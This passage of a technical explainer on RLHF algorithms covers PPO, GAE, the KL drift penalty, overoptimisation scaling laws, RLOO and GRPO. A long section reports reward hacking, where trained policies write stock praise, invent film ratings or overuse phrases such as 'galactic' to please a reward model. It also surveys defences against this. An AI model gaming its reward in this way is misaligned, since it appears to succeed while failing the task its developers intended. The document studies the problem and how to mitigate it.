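| Text | Residual of "very" | Residual of second word | Advantage of "very", λ = 0 | λ = 0.95 | λ = 1 |
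|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| very good | +0.02 | +0.70 | +0.02 | +0.685 | +0.72 |
| very bad | +0.02 | −0.30 | +0.02 | −0.265 | −0.28 |

So λ trades one kind of error for another. Lowering it makes the credit for each token depend more on the value network's predictions, which may be wrong, while raising it adds more random variation from the tokens sampled later. With only two tokens, the common choice of 0.95 gives nearly the same result as 1. The difference matters more in longer texts, because 0.95 reduces the weight of a residual 13 tokens later to about half and that of one 47 tokens later to 9%.

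The value network learns by ordinary regression. The program compares the network's prediction at each position with the reward that followed, and adjusts the network to reduce the squared difference.

### Several updates from one batch

After the first update the policy is no longer the one that wrote the texts. PPO corrects for this with the importance ratio, the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability when the policy wrote it:

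$$\rho_t(\theta) = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

A token that has become twice as likely counts double, as it would if the new policy had written the batch. The correction is only approximate, since the new policy would also have reached different partial texts, and it gets worse as the policy moves. PPO therefore maximises a clipped version:

$$L^{\text{clip}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t[\ell_t], \qquad \ell_t = \begin{cases} \hat{A}_t \cdot \min(\rho_t,\, 1+\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_t \ge 0 \\ \hat{A}_t \cdot \max(\rho_t,\, 1-\epsilon) & \text{if } \hat{A}_t < 0. \end{cases}$$

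The formula cuts the ratio off at 1 + ε when the advantage is positive and at 1 − ε when it is negative. Almost everyone sets ε to 0.2.

For example, the policy gave "good" a probability of 0.30 when it wrote the word after "very". With a reward of 1, the word's advantage is +0.70. If the reader had disliked the text and given it a reward of 0, the advantage would have been −0.30. The table shows the objective in both cases as the probability of "good" changes during the updates.

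| Current probability of "good" | Ratio | Objective, advantage +0.70 | Objective, advantage −0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.35 | −0.24 (flat) |
| 0.24 | 0.8 | 0.56 | −0.24 |
| 0.30 | 1.0 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| 0.36 | 1.2 | 0.84 | −0.36 |
| 0.45 | 1.5 | 0.84 (flat) | −0.45 |

With the positive advantage, raising the probability from 0.30 to 0.36 improves the objective. Raising it further does not, so the gradient from this token is zero above 0.36. With the negative advantage, lowering the probability from 0.30 improves the objective only down to 0.24.

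For each token, the formula limits the ratio in only one direction. Suppose the advantage is negative, but updates for other texts have raised the probability of "good" to 0.45. If the formula also limited increases in the ratio here, the objective would be flat and the mistake would remain. Without that limit, the objective of −0.45 still has a slope, so the update pushes the probability back down.

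Clipping does not guarantee that ratios stay within the limit. At the first update every ratio is 1, so nothing is clipped and PPO takes an ordinary policy-gradient step, which can overshoot the limit if the learning rate is too high. The earlier REINFORCE step raised the probability of "good" from 0.30 to 0.46, a ratio of about 1.5, and PPO's first step could do the same. Tokens also share the network's parameters, so an update for one token can push another past its limit. A limit on the ratio is also poorly suited to a large vocabulary, since the upper limit for a token with a probability of 0.001 is only 0.0012.

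The number of updates per batch varies a lot. Huang and colleagues made four passes with one update each, so clipping could affect only the last three updates. Ramamurthy and colleagues list five passes over 1,280 steps in groups of 64, which makes 100 updates. Hu and colleagues made one pass over 1,024 texts in groups of 128, which makes eight.

*Can the Environment Speak for Itself* (2026), which uses PPO as a baseline for training caregiver agents, gives the full loss that a typical program minimises:

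$$\mathcal{L} = -L^{\text{clip}} + c_1\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{value}} - c_2\,H(\pi_\theta).$$

The middle term is the value network's squared error. H is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the tokens. Subtracting it from the loss discourages the policy from becoming too certain too early. The weights there were c<sub>1</sub> = 0.5 and c<sub>2</sub> = 0.01.

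### The discount experiment on film reviews

Although γ is usually 1 for text, Ramamurthy and colleagues argued for a lower value based on results from their film-review task. They trained with three values of γ and averaged the results over five random seeds. They measured perplexity with GPT-2, where lower perplexity suggests more natural text. Before reinforcement learning, the model had a sentiment score of 0.489 and a perplexity of about 32.

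| Discount | PPO sentiment | PPO perplexity | NLPO sentiment | NLPO perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 ± 0.023 | 35.9 ± 0.9 | 0.490 ± 0.010 | 37.3 ± 5.1 |
| 0.95 | 0.605 ± 0.023 | 33.5 ± 0.4 | 0.637 ± 0.013 | 32.7 ± 0.6 |
| 1.0 | 0.651 ± 0.050 | 41.0 ± 2.9 | 0.624 ± 0.039 | 43.7 ± 2.5 |

Without discounting, PPO's text was much less natural, and its sentiment score was only slightly higher, within the variation between seeds. NLPO's text also became less natural, with no improvement in sentiment.

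Discounting explains part of this. Every continuation had 48 tokens and received its reward at the end. At a discount of 0.95, the first token gets 0.95<sup>47</sup> of the reward, or about 9%, and the average over all 48 tokens is 38%. At a discount of 0.5, a token five places before the last gets 3%, so the policy learns almost nothing except how to choose its last few words, and sentiment barely changes.

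The drift penalty on a token, by contrast, applies immediately and in full. Discounting the final reward therefore makes the penalty relatively stronger, especially for early tokens. Raising the discount factor from 0.95 to 1 would likely increase both sentiment and drift. A larger penalty with no discount might have worked just as well.

This can't be the full explanation, though. When Ramamurthy and colleagues removed the penalty, PPO's perplexity rose to 41.9, about the same as with a discount of 1, but its sentiment score rose to 0.838. Those continuations were also repetitive, with many stock phrases of praise, while the undiscounted ones were as varied as the original model's. The undiscounted runs lost about as much naturalness but gained far less in sentiment, which looks more like noisy learning than a policy exploiting its reward.

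Noise would not be surprising with so little data. If a step in their settings is one token, as in their formulation of the task, 1,280 steps per round are only about 27 continuations, or about 1,300 over the whole run. Huang and colleagues used 512 summaries per round and a million in total, and did not need a discount.

It is also unclear which discount the rest of the 2022 paper used. The text calls 0.95 the standard setting, but the hyperparameter table for the film-review task lists 0.99, and the appendix's formulas for the residual and GAE contain no discount. At 0.99, the first token receives 62% of the reward. The paper's main PPO result, a sentiment of 0.602 and a perplexity of 33.8, is nearly the same as the result at 0.95. If the runs behind the main result used 0.99, all the damage must happen between 0.99 and 1, and the share of reward reaching the first token could not explain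 it.

Most later work has not followed the recommendation. Yang and colleagues report that nearly all frameworks for training language models set the discount to 1, and that alternatives are rarely explored. The settings below come from three sources. One is a reproduction of preference training, and another is *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025), a large open training run on reasoning problems. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering* (2026) is the third, and it used PPO on Anthropic's public dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness.

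| Work | Source of reward | Discount γ | GAE λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ramamurthy and colleagues | Sentiment classifier | 0.95 or 0.99 | 0.95 |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward model for summaries | 1 | 0.95 |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | Rules that check the answer | 1 | 1 |
| *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering* | Reward model for chat | 1 | 1 |

The length of answers is a good reason for the change. With a discount of 0.95, the first token of a 500-token answer receives less than a billionth of a percent of the final reward, and even with 0.99 it receives only 0.7%. Yang and colleagues point out that a discount also favours short answers, since a longer answer shrinks the reward more. They suggest that this might be an easy way to control length, but it works only when rewards are positive. Reward models often give negative scores, and the discount then favours longer answers because they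 shrink the penalty.

The film-review result therefore seems a poor guide to training on longer answers with larger batches. It does show that the discount can matter a great deal in a small run, but none of the works above repeats the comparison at a larger scale.

### Details that decide whether a run works

The formulas leave out several choices that can ruin a run, including whether to use dropout, a common technique that switches off random parts of a network during training. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that the training loss often diverged with any dropout at all. Huang and colleagues explain that dropout makes the network give a different probability each time it processes the same text, so the importance ratios are not 1 even before the first update. A token recorded at 0.30 might come out at 0.37 the next time, and PPO would treat it as already past its limit, although the policy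 had not been updated. The estimate of drift becomes unreliable for the same reason. Both teams turned dropout off.

Sampling settings can cause a similar mismatch. Programs often divide the logits by a number called the temperature before sampling, and a temperature below 1 makes likely tokens even more likely. If "good" and "bad" have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.70, then at a temperature of 0.7, which Huang and colleagues used, the program draws "good" only 23% of the time. The update must also use 23%, because that is the probability under the policy that generated the text. Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), a reproduction of the code that OpenAI used in 2019, reports that leaving out the division by temperature made drift grow faster and performance worse, though only in an informal test.

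The sampling settings should also match between training and use. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that a policy could earn high rewards in training and still score badly in tests if the sampling method changed between the two. The effect was strongest in translation.

Researchers agree less about how to initialize the value network. Ramamurthy and colleagues copied the pre-trained language model and gave it a new final layer with random weights. OpenAI's 2019 code set that layer's weights to zero, so the initial predictions were all zero. Huang and colleagues, following Stiennon and colleagues, copied the reward model, which had already been trained to score summaries. They cite earlier work in which this improved the first updates to the policy. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself* used random weights again in 2026.

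A value network copied from the reward model begins with large errors, because the reward model's outputs are not predictions of the final reward. The reward model's training uses only its output at the end token, and its outputs at other positions are nearly meaningless. In one summary that Huang and colleagues print, they run between about −7 and +0.2 before the end token, where the score is 0.65. Copying presumably helps because the value network, once it has corrected its predictions, can use what the reward model has learned about the text.

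Developers also help the value network keep up with the policy. Hu and colleagues recommend freezing the policy at first while the value network trains, and they set the value network's learning rate to 9 × 10<sup>−6</sup>, 18 times the policy's. The value network's rate was ten times the policy's in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering* and five times in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself*. Huang and colleagues used a single learning rate for everything, including SFT and the reward model, and still got good results, so the value network evidently doesn't need a much higher rate.

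The zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, so OpenAI's 2019 code rescaled them to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 on text from the pre-trained model. Stiennon and colleagues shifted the scores so that the human-written summaries averaged 0, and Huang and colleagues did the same. Most programs also whiten the advantages by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Every batch then has some tokens with negative advantages, even if all its answers were good.

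Whitening the advantages removes most of the effect of the overall reward scale on the size of the update. The scale still matters because doubling every score without changing β halves the relative weight of the drift penalty. Huang and colleagues also tried whitening the rewards, which produced shorter summaries that did worse in comparisons.

The scale of the rewards also matters for unfinished answers. A text without an end token has no meaningful score, so Huang and colleagues gave such texts a fixed reward of −1, which they believe OpenAI also did. This teaches the policy to finish within the limit of 53 tokens if −1 is lower than an ordinary score. In one of their examples, the largest reward model gave the supervised model's summary a score of −3.4. A policy that usually scored that low would get a higher reward by never finishing.

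The implementation of the optimiser, the routine that turns gradients into parameter changes, can also affect training. OpenAI's code used TensorFlow's version of the Adam optimiser, while most newer code uses PyTorch's. Both add a small constant to a denominator to avoid dividing by nearly zero, but they add it at different points in the calculation. With the same setting, PyTorch's constant is effectively much smaller early on, so its first steps are larger. Hugging Face ran both on identical texts and rewards. After two passes, the largest importance ratio was 1.23 with TensorFlow's version and 1.81 with PyTorch's, and clipping occurred 4.4 times as often with PyTorch's. The smallest GPT-2 performed about equally well with either version, but the largest drifted much further with PyTorch's.

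These details partly explain PPO's reputation for being difficult. Hugging Face matched OpenAI's learning curves for sentiment and descriptiveness but found summarisation brittle and could not reproduce the earlier copying behaviour. Huang and colleagues reproduced the later summarisation work, using four random seeds for each model size. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter policy's summaries beat the human-written ones nearly 80% of the time. But two of the 1-billion-parameter runs drifted a long way from their starting point. They earned a higher total reward than the other runs of that size, even after the penalty, yet their summaries beat the human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

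## The penalty for drifting from the original model, and reward hacking

Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward while failing at what it was meant to measure, as happened in two of the smallest runs by Huang and colleagues. The usual precaution is to penalize the policy for drifting from the original model. A reward model learns from a limited range of text, and Liu and colleagues warn that a policy that drifts too far may exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better.

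### Measuring drift

The penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions. For a policy π and a reference model π<sub>ref</sub>, it is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right].$$

The divergence is zero if the two models give every text the same probability, and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm inside the brackets is a sum over tokens of log π(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>) − log π<sub>ref</sub>(a<sub>t</sub> | s<sub>t</sub>). PPO multiplies each of these differences by β and deducts the result at that token.

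After the REINFORCE step in the soup example, the log-ratio for "very good" is log(0.69/0.60) + log(0.46/0.30) = 0.57, so with β = 0.05 the penalty lowers that text's reward by 0.028. The log-ratio for "not good" is −0.25, because the policy now writes "not" less often, so that text gets a small bonus. The log-ratio can be negative for a single text, but its average over everything the policy writes, which is 0.056 nats here, cannot be negative.

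Ramamurthy and colleagues write the difference in reverse, as log π<sub>ref</sub> − log π, and then subtract it from the reward. Taken literally, their formula would reward the policy for drifting from the original model. This is presumably a misprint, since their penalised policies stayed much closer to the original model than the unpenalised ones.

### The best policy under the penalty

Suppose training could find the policy with the highest possible reward after the penalty. For one prompt, that policy maximises

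$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right].$$

Now define a new distribution by multiplying the reference model's probability for each text by e<sup>r/β</sup>, then dividing by the total Z so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π\*(y)/π<sub>ref</sub>(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into J cancels the reference model:

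$$J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is never positive, so J is highest when the policy equals π\*. This policy is the reference model reweighted by e<sup>r/β</sup>. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives essentially this proof, and Direct Preference Optimization uses the result to do without a separate reward model.

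The table applies the formula to the soup example, where "very good" has a reward of 1, "not bad" 0.5 and the other two texts 0.

| β | very good | very bad | not good | not bad | Expected reward | KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| 0.25 | 0.82 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.89 | 1.07 |
| No penalty | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.71 |

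"Very bad" stays 2.1 times as likely as "not good" at any positive β, because their rewards are equal. The penalty thus preserves the reference model's relative probabilities among texts with equal rewards. The formula also gives zero probability to any text that has zero probability under the reference model, however high its reward.

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior belief about what to write and the reward as evidence that updates it. Its main point is that without a penalty (the bottom row of the table), the optimum puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. A story-writing model would then produce the same story every time, which would make it useless.

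Korbak and colleagues concede that their account is little help in choosing β. The formula describes the optimum, but a real PPO run may stop far from it.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β:

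$$e = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\mathrm{KL} - \mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\mathrm{KL}_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{\text{new}} = \beta\,(1 + K e).$$

The constant K sets how fast β responds. Ziegler and colleagues used 0.1, and Ramamurthy and colleagues generally used 0.2. Suppose K is 0.2, β is 0.1, the target is 0.1 and the measured divergence is 0.15. The divergence is 50% over the target, but clipping reduces the error to 0.2, so the new β is 0.1 × (1 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.104.

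The controller can raise β by at most 4% per adjustment, so doubling it takes at least 18 adjustments, and the film-review runs had only 50 rounds of training. This slow adjustment prevents sudden jumps, but it also lets drift build up before the penalty is large enough to limit it. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) reports a PPO run with an adaptive penalty in which the reward began to fall partway through. The paper attributes this to the policy drifting so far that the penalty came to dominate the reward.

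Some developers also use the divergence as a warning sign. *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024) used an adaptive penalty and discarded any run that ended with a divergence above 20 nats, because high values tended to go with repetitive reward hacking.

### Removing the penalty on film reviews

Ramamurthy and colleagues tested several targets on the film-review task, training GPT-2 with five random seeds for each. The last column counts the word pairs that occur only once in all the output, so a lower number means more repetition.

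| PPO target | Sentiment | Perplexity | Word pairs used once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.489 | 32.2 | 47,620 |
| 0.02 | 0.546 | 33.1 | 48,380 |
| 0.05 | 0.594 | 33.8 | 46,336 |
| 0.1 | 0.602 | 33.8 | 45,158 |
| No penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 | 31,181 |

Without the penalty, the policy learned to write stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the prompt. Given a sober review of Ingmar Bergman's *Shame*, a film about the effects of war, it repeated "Great Movie!" and invented a series of ratings out of 5 and 10. The penalty did not remove the habit completely. On the same prompt, the penalised PPO policy used three exclamation marks in urging people to buy the DVD.

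Human raters saw the same trade-off. They rated the coherence of PPO's continuations 3.46 on average with the penalty and 3.16 without it (p = 0.035). NLPO's average fell by almost the same amount, from 3.49 to 3.16. The original model scored 3.60 and the human-written continuations 4.13. Agreement between raters was poor, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but it appeared with both algorithms.

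The raters also found the unpenalised continuations much more positive, at 4.36 against 3.58. The classifier was therefore right about sentiment, but the reward did not measure whether the text was a coherent review of the film in question. Ziegler and colleagues had said explicitly that in their own style tasks, labellers judged only the style and the penalty had to keep the text coherent and on topic.

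Most of the change in the table happens between a target of 0.1 and no penalty, so results from within that range would be useful. Reaching a sentiment of 0.7 might have reduced fluency very little or a great deal.

### A weak reference model

A penalty for drifting from the reference model makes sense only if that model already does the task reasonably well. Ramamurthy and colleagues found that the original T5 was very bad at both CommonGen, a sentence-writing task, and ToTTo, where the model must describe highlighted cells in a Wikipedia table. Policies trained directly from it learned to repeat parts of the input, and on CommonGen they continued to do so even after the team deducted a point for copying phrases from the prompt.

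Starting from a supervised model helped a lot. The table shows CommonGen results with METEOR as the reward. BLEU was not part of the reward. Coverage is the percentage of the required concepts that appear in the sentence.

| Training | METEOR | BLEU (up to four words) | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original T5 | 0.203 | 0.006 | 91.1 |
| PPO from original T5 | 0.220 | 0.088 | 79.7 |
| Supervised only | 0.321 | 0.329 | 94.5 |
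| PPO from supervised model | 0.327 | 0.342 | 97.7 |

The original T5 covered 91% of the concepts, but almost nothing it wrote resembled a reference sentence. Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that penalizing drift from such a model pushes the policy towards nonsense, and that the penalty should measure drift from the supervised model instead.

The advice is good, but the experiment does not show that the penalty caused the copying, because starting from the supervised model changed both the reference model and the starting policy. The initial β for the unsupervised runs was also only 0.001, a hundredth of the value for film reviews. At that value, a reward difference of 0.014 would be enough to make the optimal policy favour a text that was a million times less likely under the reference model. The penalty could have grown later, but a simpler explanation is that T5 hardly ever wrote a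 proper sentence, so PPO had few good examples to reinforce. Testing this would require starting from the supervised model while measuring drift from the original one.

### How the true reward falls as the measured reward rises

Finding out when a policy starts exploiting its reward model is expensive, because people have to judge its output repeatedly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 comparisons. They used 90% of these to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, then optimised policies against the proxies while tracking the gold model's score.

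The proxy score kept rising with more optimisation. The gold score rose at first and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d),$$

where a and b are constants that differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Setting the slope to zero gives the best place to stop. For best-of-n sampling it is d = a/2b, and for reinforcement learning it is d = e<sup>a/b − 1</sup>. With made-up values of a = 1 and b = 0.4, the gold score in reinforcement learning would peak at 20 nats and return to its starting level at 148.

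Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results at 60,000. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons both raised the gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. Larger policies gained less from the training than smaller ones, but their gold scores peaked at nearly the same divergence from the original model.

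Random errors in the proxy cannot fully explain the fall in the gold score. If the proxy were the gold score plus independent, normally distributed noise, selecting for a high proxy score would partly select for positive noise. The gold score would still rise, but more slowly than the proxy. For it to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern in the high-scoring texts, as would happen if the policy had found a kind of text that the proxy consistently overrates.

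The gold model is only a model and may miss things that people would object to. But *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods such as DPO, with GPT-4 as the judge.

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the highest achievable gain in reward grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. The argument is that M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and training can do no better than pick the best of them. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 6,000 answers is at most about 4.2 standard deviations above average, and the best of 600,000 about 5.2. A hundred times more data therefore raises that maximum gain by roughly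 a quarter. The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The proposed formula fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or its square root, but it was hard to distinguish from plain logarithmic growth, which fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy when the labels were noisy. The tests covered only best-of-N sampling and a direct reweighting of sampled answers, so nobody has shown that the rule holds for PPO.

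### The case for dropping the penalty

Gao and colleagues also varied β. At a given KL divergence, policies trained with a penalty had higher proxy scores than those trained without one, but no higher gold scores. The penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training earlier. They therefore set β to zero in all their other experiments, although they warn that the result may depend on the training settings. PPO's clipping already limits how fast the policy changes, and training without the penalty does not require the reference model at every step.

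The film-review results do not contradict this, because Ramamurthy and colleagues compared policies after the same amount of training, when the unpenalised one had drifted much further, while Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same distance from the original model. An unpenalised film-review policy might have done as well as the penalised one if training had stopped earlier.

Korbak and colleagues' argument is the best reply. Gao and colleagues measured only the average gold score, which doesn't show whether the policy still writes a variety of texts. Without a penalty, the optimal policy is a collapsed one, and stopping early only ends training before the policy gets there. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) accepts that explicit penalties often change little in practice compared with stopping at a chosen divergence from the original model, but gives a related reason to keep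 them, which is that developers often don't want the reward maximised without limit.

On this evidence, dropping the penalty is reasonable when the reward covers everything that matters and someone independently checks quality during the run. It is a poor idea when the reward measures only one property, such as sentiment, and training relies on the original model for the rest.

### Improving the reward during training

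Limiting drift doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. An ensemble can reduce them by scoring each answer with several reward models, and it can treat disagreement as a reason for caution. Aouad and colleagues cite Jacob Eisenstein and others (2023), who concluded that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate" reward hacking. This is unsurprising because models trained on similar comparisons are likely to share some mistakes, and an ensemble can't detect an error that all its members make.

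Another approach is to keep the reward model up to date. Ziegler and colleagues collected new human comparisons of the policy's output during training and retrained the reward model 19 times. On Reddit summaries, labellers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained with a fixed reward model. Retraining the reward model made no difference on the simpler style tasks.

New human labels are expensive, so Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, update the reward model without them. Their method, SAVE, predicts the average score of the policy's answers to each prompt. It treats answers that score well above that average as good examples and those well below it as bad ones, then trains the reward model to separate them more clearly. Average accuracy on six reward-model benchmarks rose from 76.0% to 77.3%. A policy trained with the improved model won 33.9%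 of its comparisons on Arena-Hard, a test of chatbot answers, up from 30.2%.

These gains are useful, but it is hard to see how SAVE could correct a serious case of reward hacking, because the reward model supplies its own labels. If it greatly overrates a stock phrase, answers containing the phrase will go into the good group, and the update will reinforce the mistake.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, use an outside large language model to update a list of penalties during training. Every five training steps, it reads 32 of the policy's answers, looks for suspicious patterns that training is reinforcing, and may add one penalty to the list. A smaller model checks every answer against the current list and deducts 0.5 from the reward for each match. The program removes a penalty once none of the sampled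 answers trigger it.

They trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on counselling and short stories, with a different reward model for each. With the reward model alone, about 60% of counselling replies eventually began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The table gives scores on separate benchmarks, at the best checkpoint and averaged over the last quarter of training.

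| Reward | Counselling, best | Counselling, late | Stories, best | Stories, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.39 | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| With evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 | 62.1 | 60.8 |

Even the late scores with penalties beat the best scores without them, so stopping the ordinary run at its peak would not have matched them. Some of the improvement may come from the outside model adding judgements that the reward model never learned. Baldo and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model on the habits they had discovered, but the policy still learned to exploit it, and adding the evolving penalties still improved the results.

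## Alternatives to PPO: group baselines and direct training on preference pairs

Ramamurthy and colleagues compared PPO with NLPO and with supervised training but left out REINFORCE, the simpler method from which PPO descends. They explain in a footnote that recent work had shown PPO to be "strictly superior to REINFORCE in multiple domains". They cite the original PPO paper, whose tests used simulated robots and Atari games rather than language models.

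Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues argued in *Back to Basics* (2024) that the simpler method is better for preference training. PPO's value network and clipping guard against the large, noisy updates that can occur when a policy starts out random. After SFT, a language model already puts most of its probability on a few tokens at each step, so its updates are much steadier. Choshen and colleagues had cited this same concentration as a reason to doubt reinforcement learning. Both could be right, since training may be stable partly because the policy explores so little.

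### Taking PPO apart

Ahmadian and colleagues removed the parts of PPO one at a time while training Llama 7B on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. They first varied λ, which sets how much the advantages depend on the value network's predictions. The reward was highest at λ = 1, where the value network is only a baseline, and got worse at 0.95, 0.5 and 0. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and turning it off did not hurt performance.

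Removing the importance ratio as well leaves what they call vanilla policy gradient, which still trains a value network. Their version of REINFORCE drops the value network, treats the whole answer as one action, and uses the average of past rewards as the baseline. RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), which they take from Wouter Kool and others (2019), samples several answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the others.

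The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's output to a reference text on 1,000 test prompts. For Reddit posts, the reference was the dataset's own summary, and for dialogue it was the answer that raters had preferred. RAFT fine-tunes the policy only on the best of several sampled answers. DPO trains directly on preference pairs.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
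|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, two answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| RAFT, four answers per prompt | 73.2% | 42.1% | 63.3% |
| REINFORCE with average baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

PPO did worse than plain REINFORCE in all three columns, which is reason enough not to assume PPO is better. But the biggest gaps probably reflect a PPO run that went wrong, because very short answers will seldom beat full ones. On dialogue with Llama, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 60.6 for RLOO with four answers and 104.4 for DPO.

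A well-tuned PPO may be about as good as RLOO at summarisation. Huang and colleagues' best PPO policy, also a Pythia 6.9B model, won nearly 80% of its comparisons with the human-written summaries, although their judge was GPT-3.5, so the figure is not strictly comparable with RLOO's.

The comparison with RAFT is fairer, because both methods sampled the same number of answers. RLOO did better every time. It learns from the bad answers as well as the best one, and it doesn't depend on identifying the best one correctly. When Ahmadian and colleagues added random noise to the rewards, RAFT's results worsened much more than RLOO's.

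### RLOO and GRPO on one prompt

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a prompt, and the reward model gives them 1.0, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. RLOO compares each answer with the average of the other three. For the first answer, that average is (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.2)/3 = 0.33, so its advantage is 1.0 − 0.33 = 0.67. In general, with k answers,

$$A_i^{\text{RLOO}} = r_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \ne i} r_j.$$

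The program multiplies the gradient of each answer's log-probability by its advantage and averages the results. Since the baseline for an answer doesn't depend on that answer, subtracting it doesn't change the update on average, as in the soup example.

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which Zhihong Shao and others introduced in 2024 in their work on DeepSeekMath, also compares answers to the same prompt. It subtracts the average of the whole group, then divides by the group's standard deviation:

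$$A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

The group's mean here is 0.5. The squared differences from it are 0.25, 0.01, 0.09 and 0.09, which average 0.11, so the standard deviation is √0.11 = 0.33. The first answer's advantage is therefore 0.5/0.33 = 1.51. (Some programs divide the sum of squares by three instead of four, which gives 1.31.)

| Answer | Reward | Average of the others | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
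|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0 | 0.33 | +0.67 | +1.51 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.47 | +0.13 | +0.30 |
| Third | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.90 |
| Fourth | 0.2 | 0.60 | −0.40 | −0.90 |

GRPO gives every token in an answer that answer's advantage. It then uses PPO's importance ratio and clipping, which allow several updates from one batch.

Including an answer's own reward in the mean has little effect, because it only shrinks each advantage by a fixed factor, here from 0.67 to 0.50. The main difference between the two methods is the division by the standard deviation.

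To see its effect, suppose the rewards had been 0.50, 0.46, 0.42 and 0.42, a tenth as far apart. RLOO's advantage for the first answer falls to 0.067, but GRPO's is still 1.51. This helps when some prompts produce a much wider range of scores than others, because no prompt dominates the update and the learning rate doesn't have to be adjusted to the reward model's scale.

But the size of the gap between scores is informative. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a rater would have a 69% chance of preferring the first answer to the last with the original scores, but only a 52% chance with the closer ones. GRPO updates the policy equally strongly in both cases, even though the smaller difference could easily be noise in the reward model. PPO implementations usually whiten advantages over the whole batch, so prompts with clear score differences count for more.

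The division can also weaken the penalty for drift relative to the rewards. If a program divides the rewards by 0.033 and then applies the penalty separately, the division multiplies the reward differences by about 30 but leaves the penalty unchanged.

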